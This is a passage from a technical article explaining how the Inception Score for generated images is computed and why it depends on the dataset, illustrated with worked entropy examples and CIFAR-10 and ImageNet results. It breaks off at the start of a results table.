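# Limits of the Inception Score: dataset dependence and the problem of setting a quality threshold

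## What the Inception Score was designed to measure

Researchers use the Inception Score to rate large sets of computer-generated images, typically 50,000 at a time, without anyone having to look at them. A program passes each image through a classifier, a neural network that names the object in a photograph. The score is high when the classifier confidently gives most images a single label and the labels vary across the set. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the score as a way to compare generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a two-year-old method of producing images.

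### Why GANs needed a score of their own

A generative model learns from a set of examples, such as photographs, to produce new ones that could have come from the same source. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) distinguishes models that define a probability for every possible image from models that only produce samples. A fully visible belief network is of the first kind. It gives the probability of each value in the image given all the values before it, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole image. GANs, as usually built, only produce samples.

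A GAN consists of two neural networks that are trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image from either the training set or the generator and estimates how likely it is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to better tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator so that more of its images pass as real. After training, the generator can make new images from new lists of random numbers.

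The quality of a GAN is hard to measure during training. An ordinary network is trained to lower a single error, so its progress can be tracked by that error. In a GAN, the generator and the discriminator each have their own error, and a step that lowers one can raise the other. A generator may also have a low error only because its discriminator is weak, so errors from two different GANs are not comparable. Salimans and colleagues describe the problem as the lack of an objective function.

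The usual test for models that define probabilities is likelihood. Researchers set aside some real images, compute the probability that each model assigns to them, and choose the model that assigns the highest probability (Barratt and Sharma, 2018, *A Note on the Inception Score*). This test is hard to apply to a GAN because its generator turns random numbers into images but gives no direct way to compute the probability of a particular photograph.

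Before 2016, researchers worked around this with a Parzen window estimate. They drew several thousand samples from the generator, placed a small bell curve around each one, and treated the sum of the curves as if it were the model's probability distribution. *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015), which introduced an early GAN called LAPGAN, used this method for lack of a known better one, while admitting that it performs poorly on data with many dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that the estimate can be badly misleading. On handwritten digits, a simple model based on k-means clustering scored 313, higher than both a GAN (225) and the real data (243), although a higher estimate should mean a better model.

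A true likelihood would not have settled the question of image quality either, and Theis and colleagues relay a neat argument for why. Take a good model p and a terrible model q that produces nothing but static. Now build a mixture that draws from p one time in a hundred and from q the rest of the time. For any image x,

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100,

and log 100 is only about 4.61. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands. So the mixture does almost exactly as well as p, although 99 in 100 of its pictures are static. The reverse case is just as easy to build. A model that stores its training photographs and hands them back will produce convincing pictures, and will have a poor likelihood on photographs it has not stored.

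Looking at samples one by one can also miss a lack of variety. A GAN can produce good pictures but very few kinds of them, a failure called mode collapse. The generator turns many different random inputs into the same output. Goodfellow says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and gives the example of a generator that makes several images of the same dog from different angles. Each image might look fine alone, so a useful score has to be based on the whole set.

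### The Inception classifier and four datasets

The classifier behind the score, Inception, is named partly after the internet meme "we need to go deeper" (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014). Salimans and colleagues cite a later version, described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015). This version takes a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, passes it through 42 layers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels. On test photographs, its first choice was wrong 21.2% of the time, and the right label was missing from its top five 5.6% of the time.

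Those 1,000 probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier has to distribute probability over its labels even when none of them fits the image. Spreading it thinly is the closest the classifier can come to indicating that no label fits.

The labels come from ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs sorted by the nouns that describe them. In work on image generation, "ImageNet" nearly always means the smaller selection described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. Some categories are much narrower than others. The organisers included 120 breeds of dog to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

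CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, while the Inception classifier takes images of 89,401 pixels, so every image must be enlarged a great deal before the classifier can process it. The small size is also the dataset's appeal, because training a GAN on CIFAR-10 takes far less computing than training one on ImageNet.

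The other two datasets each contain one kind of picture. CelebA contains about 200,000 pictures of celebrity faces, twenty for each of 10,000 people. Liu, Luo and colleagues built it to train programs that describe faces, as reported in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). Each image comes with forty yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs or smiling, but the dataset has no object classes.

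LSUN (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015) is a collection of images of scenes and objects, with about a million or more in each category. Paying people to label that many was too expensive, so the researchers had people label a small sample from each category, trained a network on the sample, used it to label the clear cases, and repeated the process on the doubtful ones. About nine in ten of the resulting labels are correct. Image generation researchers often train on only the bedroom category, which has 3,033,042 images according to *Vision-based Real Estate Price Estimation* (2017).

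### A substitute for human judges

Most of the 2016 paper is about methods for training GANs, and Salimans and colleagues needed a way to tell whether those methods produced better images. They put up a web page and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort real images from generated ones. The results varied with how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. They also changed drastically when the workers got feedback on their mistakes, because the workers then learned where to look for flaws and judged the same kind of image more harshly.

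A fixed classifier avoids these problems and is inexpensive to run. Salimans and colleagues reasoned that it should put most of the probability on a few labels when shown a recognisable image. They also wanted the generator to make varied images, so the labels across the whole set should be spread widely. The score combines both criteria by taking the exponential of the average divergence between the label probabilities for each image and the average label probabilities for the set. Because the score partly measures variety, they advised computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 images.

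"Improved Techniques for Training GANs", which introduced the Inception Score, describes it as a measure of "objectness". The paper gives some reason to expect objectness to go together with visual quality. Human annotators thought generated images looked better when the discriminator was trained to name the object in an image as well as to spot fakes. The paper tentatively attributes this to human vision being strongly attuned to whatever reveals an object's class, and less sensitive to local detail that does not help identify it. That is plausible for pictures of frogs and trucks, but it is less clear what objectness could add in a set of faces, where every picture shows the same kind of object and the only question is whether it looks right.

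"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" tested the score on CIFAR-10 by removing one training technique at a time from its best model and scoring 50,000 images from each version. Real CIFAR-10 images scored highest, models that had even partly collapsed scored low, and the ranking in between agreed with the researchers' own opinion of the pictures. The researchers also ran a check with Mechanical Turk workers. These results are decent evidence that the score can order closely related models on one dataset, but thin evidence for anything wider, because the dataset was small, the models were variations on one design, and some of the judges had developed the score themselves.

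Salimans and colleagues called the Inception Score a "rough guide" for evaluating models trained with some other objective. A generator trained to raise the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels confidently even though they don't look like what the label names. They proposed the score for comparing models and did not set a threshold for acceptable quality.

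The score did not end the argument about evaluation. Goodfellow, one of its inventors, still wrote in his tutorial at the end of the same year that there was "no clearly justified way to quantitatively score samples". *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) argued that the new measure rests largely on visual quality, which can be a misleading way to evaluate a model. It instead estimated likelihoods for GANs with annealed importance sampling, a heavier statistical technique. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Likelihood matters to someone who wants to know whether a model has captured the full range of its data, but much less to someone who wants usable pictures, as the example of the mixture with static shows.

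### Where researchers still report it

Researchers quickly adopted the score and used it well beyond the setting of the original test. In 2018, Barratt and Sharma called it the most widely used metric for image-generating models. They noted its use on models trained on images of bedrooms, flowers, celebrity faces and other subjects.

The Inception Score is now used mainly for class-conditional generation on ImageNet, where a researcher names one of the 1,000 categories and the model produces a picture of it. The score was meant for GANs, but the models it is used on are now mostly of other kinds, such as diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) reports the score in its main results table, including for a rival model from 2025. The table also reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a later metric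 that compares the classifier's internal features for generated and real images.

Researchers differ in how much weight they put on the Inception Score. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports it together with FID "to facilitate comparison with prior work". *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss* (2026) presents the highest Inception Score, along with the best FID, as an achievement of its method.

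The Inception Score is naturally suited to ImageNet. The generator's categories there are the labels that the classifier learned, so every image can get a confident and correct label. This is not true of CelebA or LSUN bedrooms, and it is only loosely true of CIFAR-10, whose single class "dog" corresponds to 120 breeds in ImageNet.

Suppose someone reports an Inception Score of 8 for a new image generator. A reader would want to know whether an 8 means the images are clear, varied, or both, and whether an 8 on faces means the same as an 8 on CIFAR-10. If the generator is meant for actual use, somebody also has to decide whether 8 is good enough. That requires a threshold and some reason to think that people who looked at the images would set it in the same place.

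## How the score is computed and what one number can tell

An Inception Score of 8 can come from clear pictures of eight kinds of object or from vaguer pictures of many more kinds, because the formula combines clarity and variety into one number.

### From images to one number

The Inception classifier turns each generated image x into a label distribution p(y|x), a list of 1,000 probabilities. The program then averages these lists label by label to get the average label distribution p(y). For example, if the classifier assigns "tree frog" a probability of 1 for one image in ten and 0 for the other nine, the probability of "tree frog" in p(y) is 0.1.

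Next, the program compares each image's label distribution with the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x) = Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|x) / p(y)].

The sum runs over all the labels. The divergence is zero if the image's label distribution equals the average, and it grows as the two distributions differ more. For each tree frog image, one label has all the probability, so the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

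Finally, the program takes the mean of the divergences and raises e to that power:

IS = exp[mean of D(x) over all images].

Salimans and colleagues added the exponential to make the values easier to compare. It does not change which of two sets scores higher. Barratt and Sharma would leave it out, partly because the mean divergence already has a standard meaning in information theory. Programs typically split the images into ten blocks, compute a separate score for each, and report the average.

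### Two entropies, and a scale from 1 to 1,000

That standard meaning comes from entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one label has everything and ln 1,000, or about 6.91, when 1,000 labels have equal shares. Splitting the logarithm in the divergence gives

D(x) = Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) ln p(y).

The sum before the minus sign is the entropy of the image's own labels, with its sign reversed. In the other sum, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so taking the mean over the set simply replaces p(y|x) with p(y). What remains is

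ln(IS) = H(y) − H(y|x),

where H(y) is the entropy of the average label distribution and H(y|x) is the mean entropy of the individual images. This difference is the mutual information between image and label. Someone guessing the label of an unseen image from the set starts with an uncertainty of H(y). Learning the classifier's output for that image leaves an uncertainty of H(y|x), on average, and the logarithm of the score is the size of the reduction.

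Researchers usually equate a high H(y) with diversity and a low H(y|x) with fidelity, as *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) does.

The same equation gives the limits of the scale. An average of several distributions is at least as spread out as they are on average, so H(y) is never smaller than H(y|x) and the score is never below 1. At the other end, H(y|x) cannot fall below zero and H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000, so the score cannot exceed 1,000. (Barratt and Sharma found that the most common code uses a version of the classifier with 1,008 outputs, which raises the theoretical limit slightly.)

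According to *Poolformer* (2025), a generator reaches the maximum Inception Score when its images cover all the labels evenly and the classifier is certain about each one. It gets the minimum score of 1 when the classifier's output is the same for every image. Even 50,000 flawless photographs would score 1 if the classifier assigned them all to the same breed of dog with complete certainty.

### The score as a count of labels

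Ecologists measure diversity with the exponential of entropy, and *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that the Vendi Score, a newer metric for datasets, builds on the same idea. In a forest with four equally common tree species, the effective number of species is four. If nearly all the trees belong to one species, the effective number is close to one, even if the forest also has many rare species.

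The Inception Score is a ratio of two such numbers:

IS = effective number of labels in the set / effective number of labels per image.

A score of 8 could therefore be 8 divided by 1, with eight kinds of object and only one plausible label for each image. It could also be 80 divided by 10, with 80 kinds of object but ten plausible labels for a typical image.

These labels come from the classifier, which may use finer categories than the dataset does. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a score of 6.24 for generated images based on AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces with three classes (cat, dog and wild). An effective number of labels above three is possible only because the classifier has more than three labels.

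### Different sets with the same score

In a simple example, a classifier has four labels: cat, dog, ship and truck. A generator makes equal numbers of cats and ships, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 for every image. The average label distribution is then 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for ship. Each image's distribution has a divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 from that average, so the score is e^0.693 = 2.0.

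A different generator makes all four kinds in equal numbers, but less clearly. Each image gets a probability of 0.81 on its main label and about 0.063 on each of the other three. The average is now 0.25 for every label, and each image has a divergence of

0.81 ln(0.81/0.25) + 0.19 ln(0.063/0.25) ≈ 0.952 − 0.261 = 0.691.

The score is again about 2.0. The table adds three more sets for comparison.

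| Set of images | H(y) | H(y\|x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, full confidence | 0.693 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Four labels, 0.81 on the main label | 1.386 | 0.695 | 2.0 |
| Four labels, full confidence | 1.386 | 0 | 4.0 |
| One label, full confidence | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No clear label, 0.25 on each | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.0 |

One generator makes sharp pictures of only cats and ships, two of the four subjects, while the other covers all four with some blur. Someone choosing between them would probably have a strong preference, depending on what the pictures were for, but the score would not help them choose. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (Ben-Yosef and Weinshall, 2018) lists this merging of quality and diversity among the score's drawbacks and proposes measuring the two separately.

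The score also falls steeply as the classifier becomes less certain. In the table, lowering the main label's probability from 1 to 0.81 halves the score from 4 to 2, even though the classifier's first choice is still the intended label for every image.

### No training images in the formula

The Inception Score is computed only from generated images, not from the photographs that the generator learned from. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage, because the score cannot reflect how far the generated images are from real ones.

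Barratt and Sharma illustrate the problem with an example in which each data point is a single number instead of an image. The real data come equally often from two classes, which follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on −1 and +1. Both have a variance of 2, so they overlap heavily. The best possible classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities for numbers near zero and increasingly unequal ones further out. With two classes, the highest possible score is 2.

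A generator that reproduces the real data exactly scores only about 1.22, because many of its numbers fall where the classes overlap. A generator that picks numbers uniformly between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97, although about 98% of the real data lie between −4 and 4. The highest-scoring generator outputs plus infinity half the time and minus infinity the other half. Likewise, a faithful copy of a real image dataset has to include its ambiguous photographs, each of which lowers the score.

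Uneven datasets cause a similar problem. If all images are perfectly clear and the real data contain nine cats for every ship, a generator that reproduces that ratio scores 1.38, while one that makes equal numbers of each scores 2.0.

An attempt to fix this, called the Mode Score, added the average label distribution of the training data, p_train(y), to the formula. Its logarithm is

mean of D(p(y|x) ‖ p_train(y)) − D(p(y) ‖ p_train(y)),

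where D again stands for the divergence between two distributions. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, expanded both parts into entropies and found that every term containing the training data cancels. What is left is H(y) − H(y|x), so the Mode Score is the Inception Score under another name.

The score also does not detect copying. Barratt and Sharma point out that a program that memorised a suitable part of the training set would score extremely well, so they want researchers to report a separate check for memorisation alongside the score.

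### Repetition within a label

The formula uses only the label distribution that the classifier predicts for each image. Replacing every cat in a set with copies of a single cat would not change the score if the classifier gave all the cats the same probabilities. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) concludes that a generator could maximise the score with one good image per class. The score can therefore reveal mode collapse when whole labels disappear, but not when the images within each label become near copies.

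An experiment by Zhou and colleagues on CIFAR-10 shows this. They trained a GAN with an extra classifier that steered each image towards a class, and measured how similar random pairs of images were within each class. In the worst class the similarity averaged 0.61, which they took as a sign of collapse. When they cut the weight of the extra classifier to a tenth, the figure fell to 0.35 and they saw no obvious collapse. The Inception Score also fell, from 7.41 to 7.19, so anyone choosing by the score would have kept the collapsed model. The change may have made individual images less recognisable too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition.

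The effect is much larger in class-conditional models. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN and a way to trade variety for quality after training. The method redraws any random input whose value is too far from zero, which improves individual images but makes them more alike. It raised the score of a deeper version of BigGAN from 124.5 to as much as 253 on ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels. Real photographs of that size score about 166, so a generator can score higher than real photographs partly by leaving out their variety. Redrawing the inputs also worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance, which does depend on variety within a class, from 5.7 to 25.

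Whether the lost variety matters depends on what the images are for. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019) trained new classifiers on BigGAN images and tested the classifiers' accuracy on real photographs. The BigGAN settings that produced the most accurate classifiers had rather poor Inception Scores.

Researchers have tried to repair the formula. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, describes a modified score that also compares images within the same label. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, split the score for class-conditional models into two factors:

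IS = between-class factor × within-class factor.

The between-class factor measures how much the labels differ from one requested class to another, and should be high. The within-class factor measures how much the labels vary among images made for the same request, and should be low. The Inception Score is the product of the two, so it can be high even when both factors are bad. Suppose a generator receives requests for cats, dogs, ships and trucks, but returns a perfectly clear image of one of the four at random, whatever the request. Its between-class factor is 1 and its within-class factor is 4, so its Inception Score is 4, the maximum for four classes.

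A classifier with finer labels can detect some of the repetition. If "dog" is a single label, making only one breed doesn't lower a generator's score, but with 120 breed labels it lowers the score considerably. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why an ImageNet classifier can be a good choice for CIFAR-10.

### A score for a set, not for an image

Each image has its own divergence, but this can't rate the image on its own because it depends on the rest of the set through p(y). In the four-label example, an image classified as a cat with certainty contributes 0.693 in the set of cats and ships, 1.386 in a set of four equally common and equally clear kinds, and 0 in a set made up entirely of such cats. A set with only one image always scores 1, because the image's label probabilities are the same as the set's average.

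The mean can also hide many failures. Suppose half of a generator's images are flawless and cover all 1,000 labels evenly, and the other half are so featureless that the classifier gives every label equal probability. The flawless images each have a divergence of ln 1,000 and the featureless ones have zero, so the mean is half of ln 1,000 and the score is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. A second generator that makes only flawless images, spread evenly over 32 labels, would score 32. A cutoff at 30 would accept both generators, although half of the first one's images are unusable.

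### Quality or variety?

In the original tests, the score agreed with human judges of image quality. But Zhou and colleagues concluded that, with a classifier trained on ImageNet, it "mainly tracks the diversity of the generator", and that there was no reliable evidence it measures image quality.

Part of their case comes from recording both entropies while training GANs on CIFAR-10. If H(y) measures variety, it should rise as a generator learns to make more kinds of object, but it usually fell. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2017), an earlier note by three of the same researchers, had reported that H(y) kept oscillating. H(y|x) was also a doubtful measure of quality, since it differed widely between classes even for real photographs.

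The table of four-label sets suggests why H(y) might fall. Featureless images have the highest possible H(y), because the classifier spreads its probability over every label for each image, so the average is spread out too. As objects become recognisable, the classifier assigns more probability to the labels that fit them, and H(y) can drop even though the images are becoming more varied. This is a good reason not to interpret either entropy alone, but it does not show that the score tracks variety rather than quality. When H(y) falls, the score can rise only if H(y|x) falls by more, which means the classifier is becoming more certain about individual images.

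Zhou and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they gave each point in a set its own label with full confidence, removed some points at random, and computed the mean divergence of the rest. They repeated the removal 1,000 times, both for equally common points and for points whose frequencies followed a bell curve. The divergence generally rose with the number of classes kept, so the score does respond to missing classes. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because H(y|x) is zero with full confidence, and if the classes are equally common, the score equals the number of classes left. The simulation contained no unclear images, so it could not test whether the score responds to quality.

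A more telling comparison is between two versions of Zhou and colleagues' own GAN. One had a class fixed in advance for each image, and the other chose the class during training. The second version had the higher Inception Score, 8.83 against 8.35. The version with fixed classes did better on the AM Score, which Zhou and colleagues designed to measure quality more accurately, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself. They attribute the difference to the fixed classes, which they say caused slight repetition but improved the individual images. This fits their conclusion if one accepts the AM Score as the measure of quality.

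*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) provides evidence in the other direction. Ho and Salimans trained a diffusion model to predict each step both with and without the requested category, then exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. Increasing this exaggeration, known as guidance, made individual images clearer but less varied. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the Inception Score rose from about 82 with no guidance to about 421 with the strongest. The score should have fallen if it mainly tracked variety in the everyday sense. The method uses no classifier to steer the images, so the rise did not come from adversarial examples, although the strongly guided images had noticeably saturated colours.

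The two findings are compatible because the models can lose different kinds of variety. Ho and Salimans specified which ImageNet categories to generate, so the variety they lost was mostly within a label, where it does not affect the score, and the gain in clarity counted in full. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 without specified categories can lose whole kinds of object, which reduces variety between labels and has a large effect on the score.

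The original experiments cannot show whether the score responds to the variety of the images or to their visual quality. When Salimans and colleagues removed one technique at a time, removing the one that lets the discriminator compare images with each other, and so notice repetition, caused a very large drop in the score. This suggests that the score responds to variety. But the same technique had also made the images more visually appealing, so human judges could have agreed with the score in either case. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the score may agree with human judgement because variety and quality usually improve together.

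Researchers still describe the Inception Score as a measure of either quality or diversity. Ho and Salimans, the latter of whom helped invent the score, call it a metric of perceptual quality, while *Beyond the Loss Curve* reports it under the heading "Diversity".

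## CIFAR-10: what an ImageNet classifier sees in ten small classes

Real photographs from CIFAR-10 have an Inception Score of about 11.2, although the dataset has only ten classes. Barratt and Sharma measured 11.24 on 50,000 training images, and Zhou and colleagues list the same figure. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports 11.41, and *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) reports 11.95. Barratt and Sharma got 10.85 and 9.74 with two other versions of the classifier.

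### Why ten is not the ceiling

The Inception Score's upper limit is still 1,000 on CIFAR-10 because it depends on the number of labels the classifier has, not the number of classes in the dataset. The limit would be ten only if the classifier gave every image in a class the same label distribution.

An ImageNet classifier can make finer distinctions than CIFAR-10's ten classes. Suppose it never confused those classes, but confidently labeled half of the trucks "moving van" and the other half "garbage truck", and split each of the other classes evenly between two labels in the same way. The score would then be 20.

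The two factors that Benny and colleagues defined for class-conditional models also apply to CIFAR-10, with the dataset's own classes in place of the requested ones. With ten classes, the between-class factor cannot exceed 10, so a score of 11.24 requires a within-class factor of at least 1.12. The within-class factor is probably higher, because the classifier confuses some of the classes, which lowers the between-class factor below 10.

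### Moving vans and milk cans

Barratt and Sharma list the classifier's ten most frequent labels for CIFAR-10 images: moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, threshing machine, hartebeest, amphibian, Japanese spaniel, fox squirrel and milk can. "Moving van", "container ship" and "airliner" are reasonable labels for trucks, ships and airplanes, but CIFAR-10 has no class for squirrels or milk cans. Barratt and Sharma take the odd labels as a sign that the average label distribution p(y) is far from correct.

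The list is a little less strange than it looks. Barratt and Sharma describe sorrel as a garden herb, but the ImageNet category is a reddish-brown horse, and "amphibian" means an amphibious vehicle. A hartebeest is an antelope, which is a fair substitute for a deer. More significantly, none of the ten labels is a bird, a cat or a frog.

ImageNet's narrow categories help explain this. The classifier has no label for "cat", so it divides the probability for a cat among several breeds. Even a clear picture of a cat can then have a spread-out label distribution, which lowers the score.

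### Twenty-five labels for one picture

Barratt and Sharma also measured the average entropy of the label distribution for three sets of images. They give it in bits (logarithms to base 2), so the maximum for 1,000 labels is about 10. The last column of the table shows each entropy as an effective number of labels.

| Images | Average label entropy (bits) | Effective number of labels per image |
|---|---|---|
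| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.664 | 25 |
| Random pixels | 6.512 | 91 |

By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to random noise than to ImageNet photographs. The Inception Score is based on the assumption that the classifier labels good images confidently, which is mostly untrue for real CIFAR-10 images.

The entropies also give a rough idea of how many labels the classifier uses across the whole set. A score of 9.74 is 3.28 bits, and the logarithm of the score is H(y) − H(y|x), so

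H(y) = 3.28 + 4.66 ≈ 7.9 bits,

the equivalent of some 250 equally used labels. This calculation assumes that one network produced both the score and the entropies, which Barratt and Sharma do not specify. Starting from 11.24 instead gives about 285 labels. Either way, the score is near ten because roughly 250 divided by 25 is ten, and not because the classifier recognises ten clear classes.

The same calculation gives a sensible answer for ImageNet. Brock and colleagues report a score of 234 for validation photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. Combined with the 1.97 bits above, that score implies about 900 effective labels, close to the full 1,000.

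ImageNet's narrow categories cannot fully explain the uncertainty on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has five labels for domestic cats, and an even split among them gives only 2.3 bits of uncertainty. Image size also matters. *Instance Selection for GANs* (2020) reports that real ImageNet photographs have an Inception Score of 225.9 at 256 by 256 pixels, 148.2 at 128 by 128, and 59.1 at 64 by 64. The labels fit these photographs equally well at every size, so the drop comes from lost detail.

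That drop is about 1.9 bits. If p(y) stays roughly the same, this is about 70% of the entropy gap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 images are smaller still, at 32 by 32 pixels. Much of the classifier's uncertainty may therefore come from the small image size, with the mismatched labels adding to it.

### Trucks and birds

The classifier's predictions are much more concentrated for some classes than for others. Zhou and colleagues found a mean label entropy of 2.14 for real trucks and 3.80 for real birds, using natural logarithms (about 3.09 and 5.48 bits). This is equivalent to spreading the prediction evenly over about 8 or 9 labels for a typical truck and about 45 for a typical bird. Individual photographs vary even more, with some entropies below 1 and others above 6, out of a maximum of about 6.91.

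Zhou and colleagues conclude that the score strongly favours some real images over others. A generator might then raise its score by making more trucks and fewer birds, without improving any picture. If a tenth of its images were birds and it replaced them all with trucks, the mean entropy would fall by 0.166, which by itself would raise the score by 18%.

The actual gain would be smaller, possibly zero, because the set would also lose its bird labels, which would lower H(y). An image also contributes less when its labels are common in the set, and this puts trucks at a disadvantage because "moving van" is the most common label. The two entropies show a clear bias in the classifier's confidence, but not how much that bias affects the score.

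### The same models under two classifiers

If the mismatch matters, scoring the same models with a different classifier should change their ranking. *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) reports this test. The paper introduces α-GAN, which combines a GAN with an encoder. The encoder turns each real image into a short list of numbers, and the generator has to rebuild the image from it. This is meant to discourage mode collapse, since the generator has to be able to reproduce every training image.

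Rosca and colleagues compared α-GAN on CIFAR-10 with two ordinary GANs, DCGAN and WGAN-GP, and with AGE, which also has an encoder. None of the four models used class labels. The researchers trained each model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and computed two Inception Scores for the results. One used the standard ImageNet classifier. The other used a smaller network that they had trained on CIFAR-10, which mislabelled 5.5% of the test images.

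α-GAN had the best score with the ImageNet classifier, while WGAN-GP had the best with the CIFAR-10 classifier and also varied less from one setting to another. In one sweep of settings, 15% of the runs were in the top half by the ImageNet score but the bottom half by the CIFAR-10 score.

If the two rankings were unrelated, that 15% would be 25%. The halves are equal in size, so another 15% of the runs must have moved the opposite way. In total, 30% changed halves, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If both scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6. The two scores measure something in common, but a researcher who used one of them to discard the worse half of the runs would lose many that rank in the better half on the other.

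Rosca and colleagues conclude that an ImageNet-based score can mislead when it ranks models trained on another dataset. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because the ImageNet score was the one that favoured their own model. However, the disagreement between the two rankings does not alone show which classifier is right, and they did not compare either ranking with human ratings.

Another measure also put WGAN-GP first on CIFAR-10. It was a separate network trained to tell generated images from real ones that the generators had never used. But this network was of the same type as the one WGAN-GP trains against, so it may have favoured that model.

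Real test images scored 11.25 with the ImageNet classifier and 9.18 with the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only ten labels and so cannot give a score above 10. If the CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions are spread evenly over the classes, its score means about 1.09 effective labels per image. The ImageNet classifier's figure is 25.

### A classifier trained on the dataset itself

Barratt and Sharma recommend keeping the original Inception Score for ImageNet generators and, for other generators, using a classifier trained on the relevant dataset. This removes most of the classifier's uncertainty about real images. When Zhou and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its predictions had an entropy below 0.05 for 99.6% of the real training images.

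Zhou and colleagues object that the score misses repetition when it uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, because that classifier lacks ImageNet's finer labels. A generator that repeated one clear picture of each class would score 10, more than the 9.18 that real test images scored with Rosca and colleagues' classifier.

Their solution was to keep the ImageNet classifier for the Inception Score and report the AM Score next to it, computed with a matched classifier:

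AM Score = D(p_train(y) ‖ p(y)) + H(y|x).

Lower values are better, because the divergence is zero when the generated images have the same mix of classes as the training images, and H(y|x) is zero when the classifier assigns each image to a single class with probability 1.

The objection is sound in principle, but Zhou and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on the ImageNet classifier to catch repetition. Their collapsed GAN had a higher Inception Score than the repaired version and also a better AM Score, 0.17 against 0.23. They could not detect the collapse with either classifier, only by comparing pairs of images directly.

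A matched classifier has another weakness, which Brock and colleagues observed on ImageNet. At 128 by 128 pixels, the photographs used to train the classifier score 233, while validation photographs score 166. They attribute the gap to the classifier's greater confidence about images it was trained on. If the generator and the classifier share a training set, a generator that copies its training images could score higher for the same reason. A matched classifier is also unavailable for datasets without object classes, such as CelebA.

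Most researchers have kept the ImageNet classifier, sometimes with a warning. *Continuous Adversarial MeanFlow for Few-Step Generative Adaptation from Any Parameterization* (2026), which adapts existing generators to new datasets, calls the score "biased towards ImageNet-like distributions" and uses it only as a supporting metric. However, the paper's Inception Scores mostly followed the same trends as its other metrics.

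### CIFAR-10 scores since 2016

The best GAN that Salimans and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 8.09. A year later, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) reported 8.80. Its method starts with very small images and adds layers to both networks during training, so the generator learns the overall structure before the details.

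Comparing those two numbers understates the improvement, because the 2016 model used class labels in training and the 2017 model did not. The best 2016 score without labels was 6.86. Karras and colleagues attribute the gap between scores with and without labels mainly to "ghosts", images that fall between two classes. Labels help a generator avoid many of these.

Karras and colleagues say that the 8.80 was also a lucky result, the highest score they saw in any training run. The highest scores from each of ten runs with different random starting points averaged 8.56, which they consider more meaningful. The difference of 0.24 is larger than many of the improvements that papers of the time claimed as new records.

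Diffusion models and GANs both passed a score of 9 in the following years. *Adversarial Score identity Distillation* (2024) lists 9.46 for DDPM, an early diffusion model, and 9.83 for StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed to learn from limited data. It also introduces SiDA, which trains a generator to imitate an existing diffusion model, EDM, while a discriminator compares the generator's images with real ones. The generator makes an image in one step and scores 10.32, compared with 9.68 for EDM, which needs 35 steps.

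| Year | Model | Labels used in training | Inception Score |
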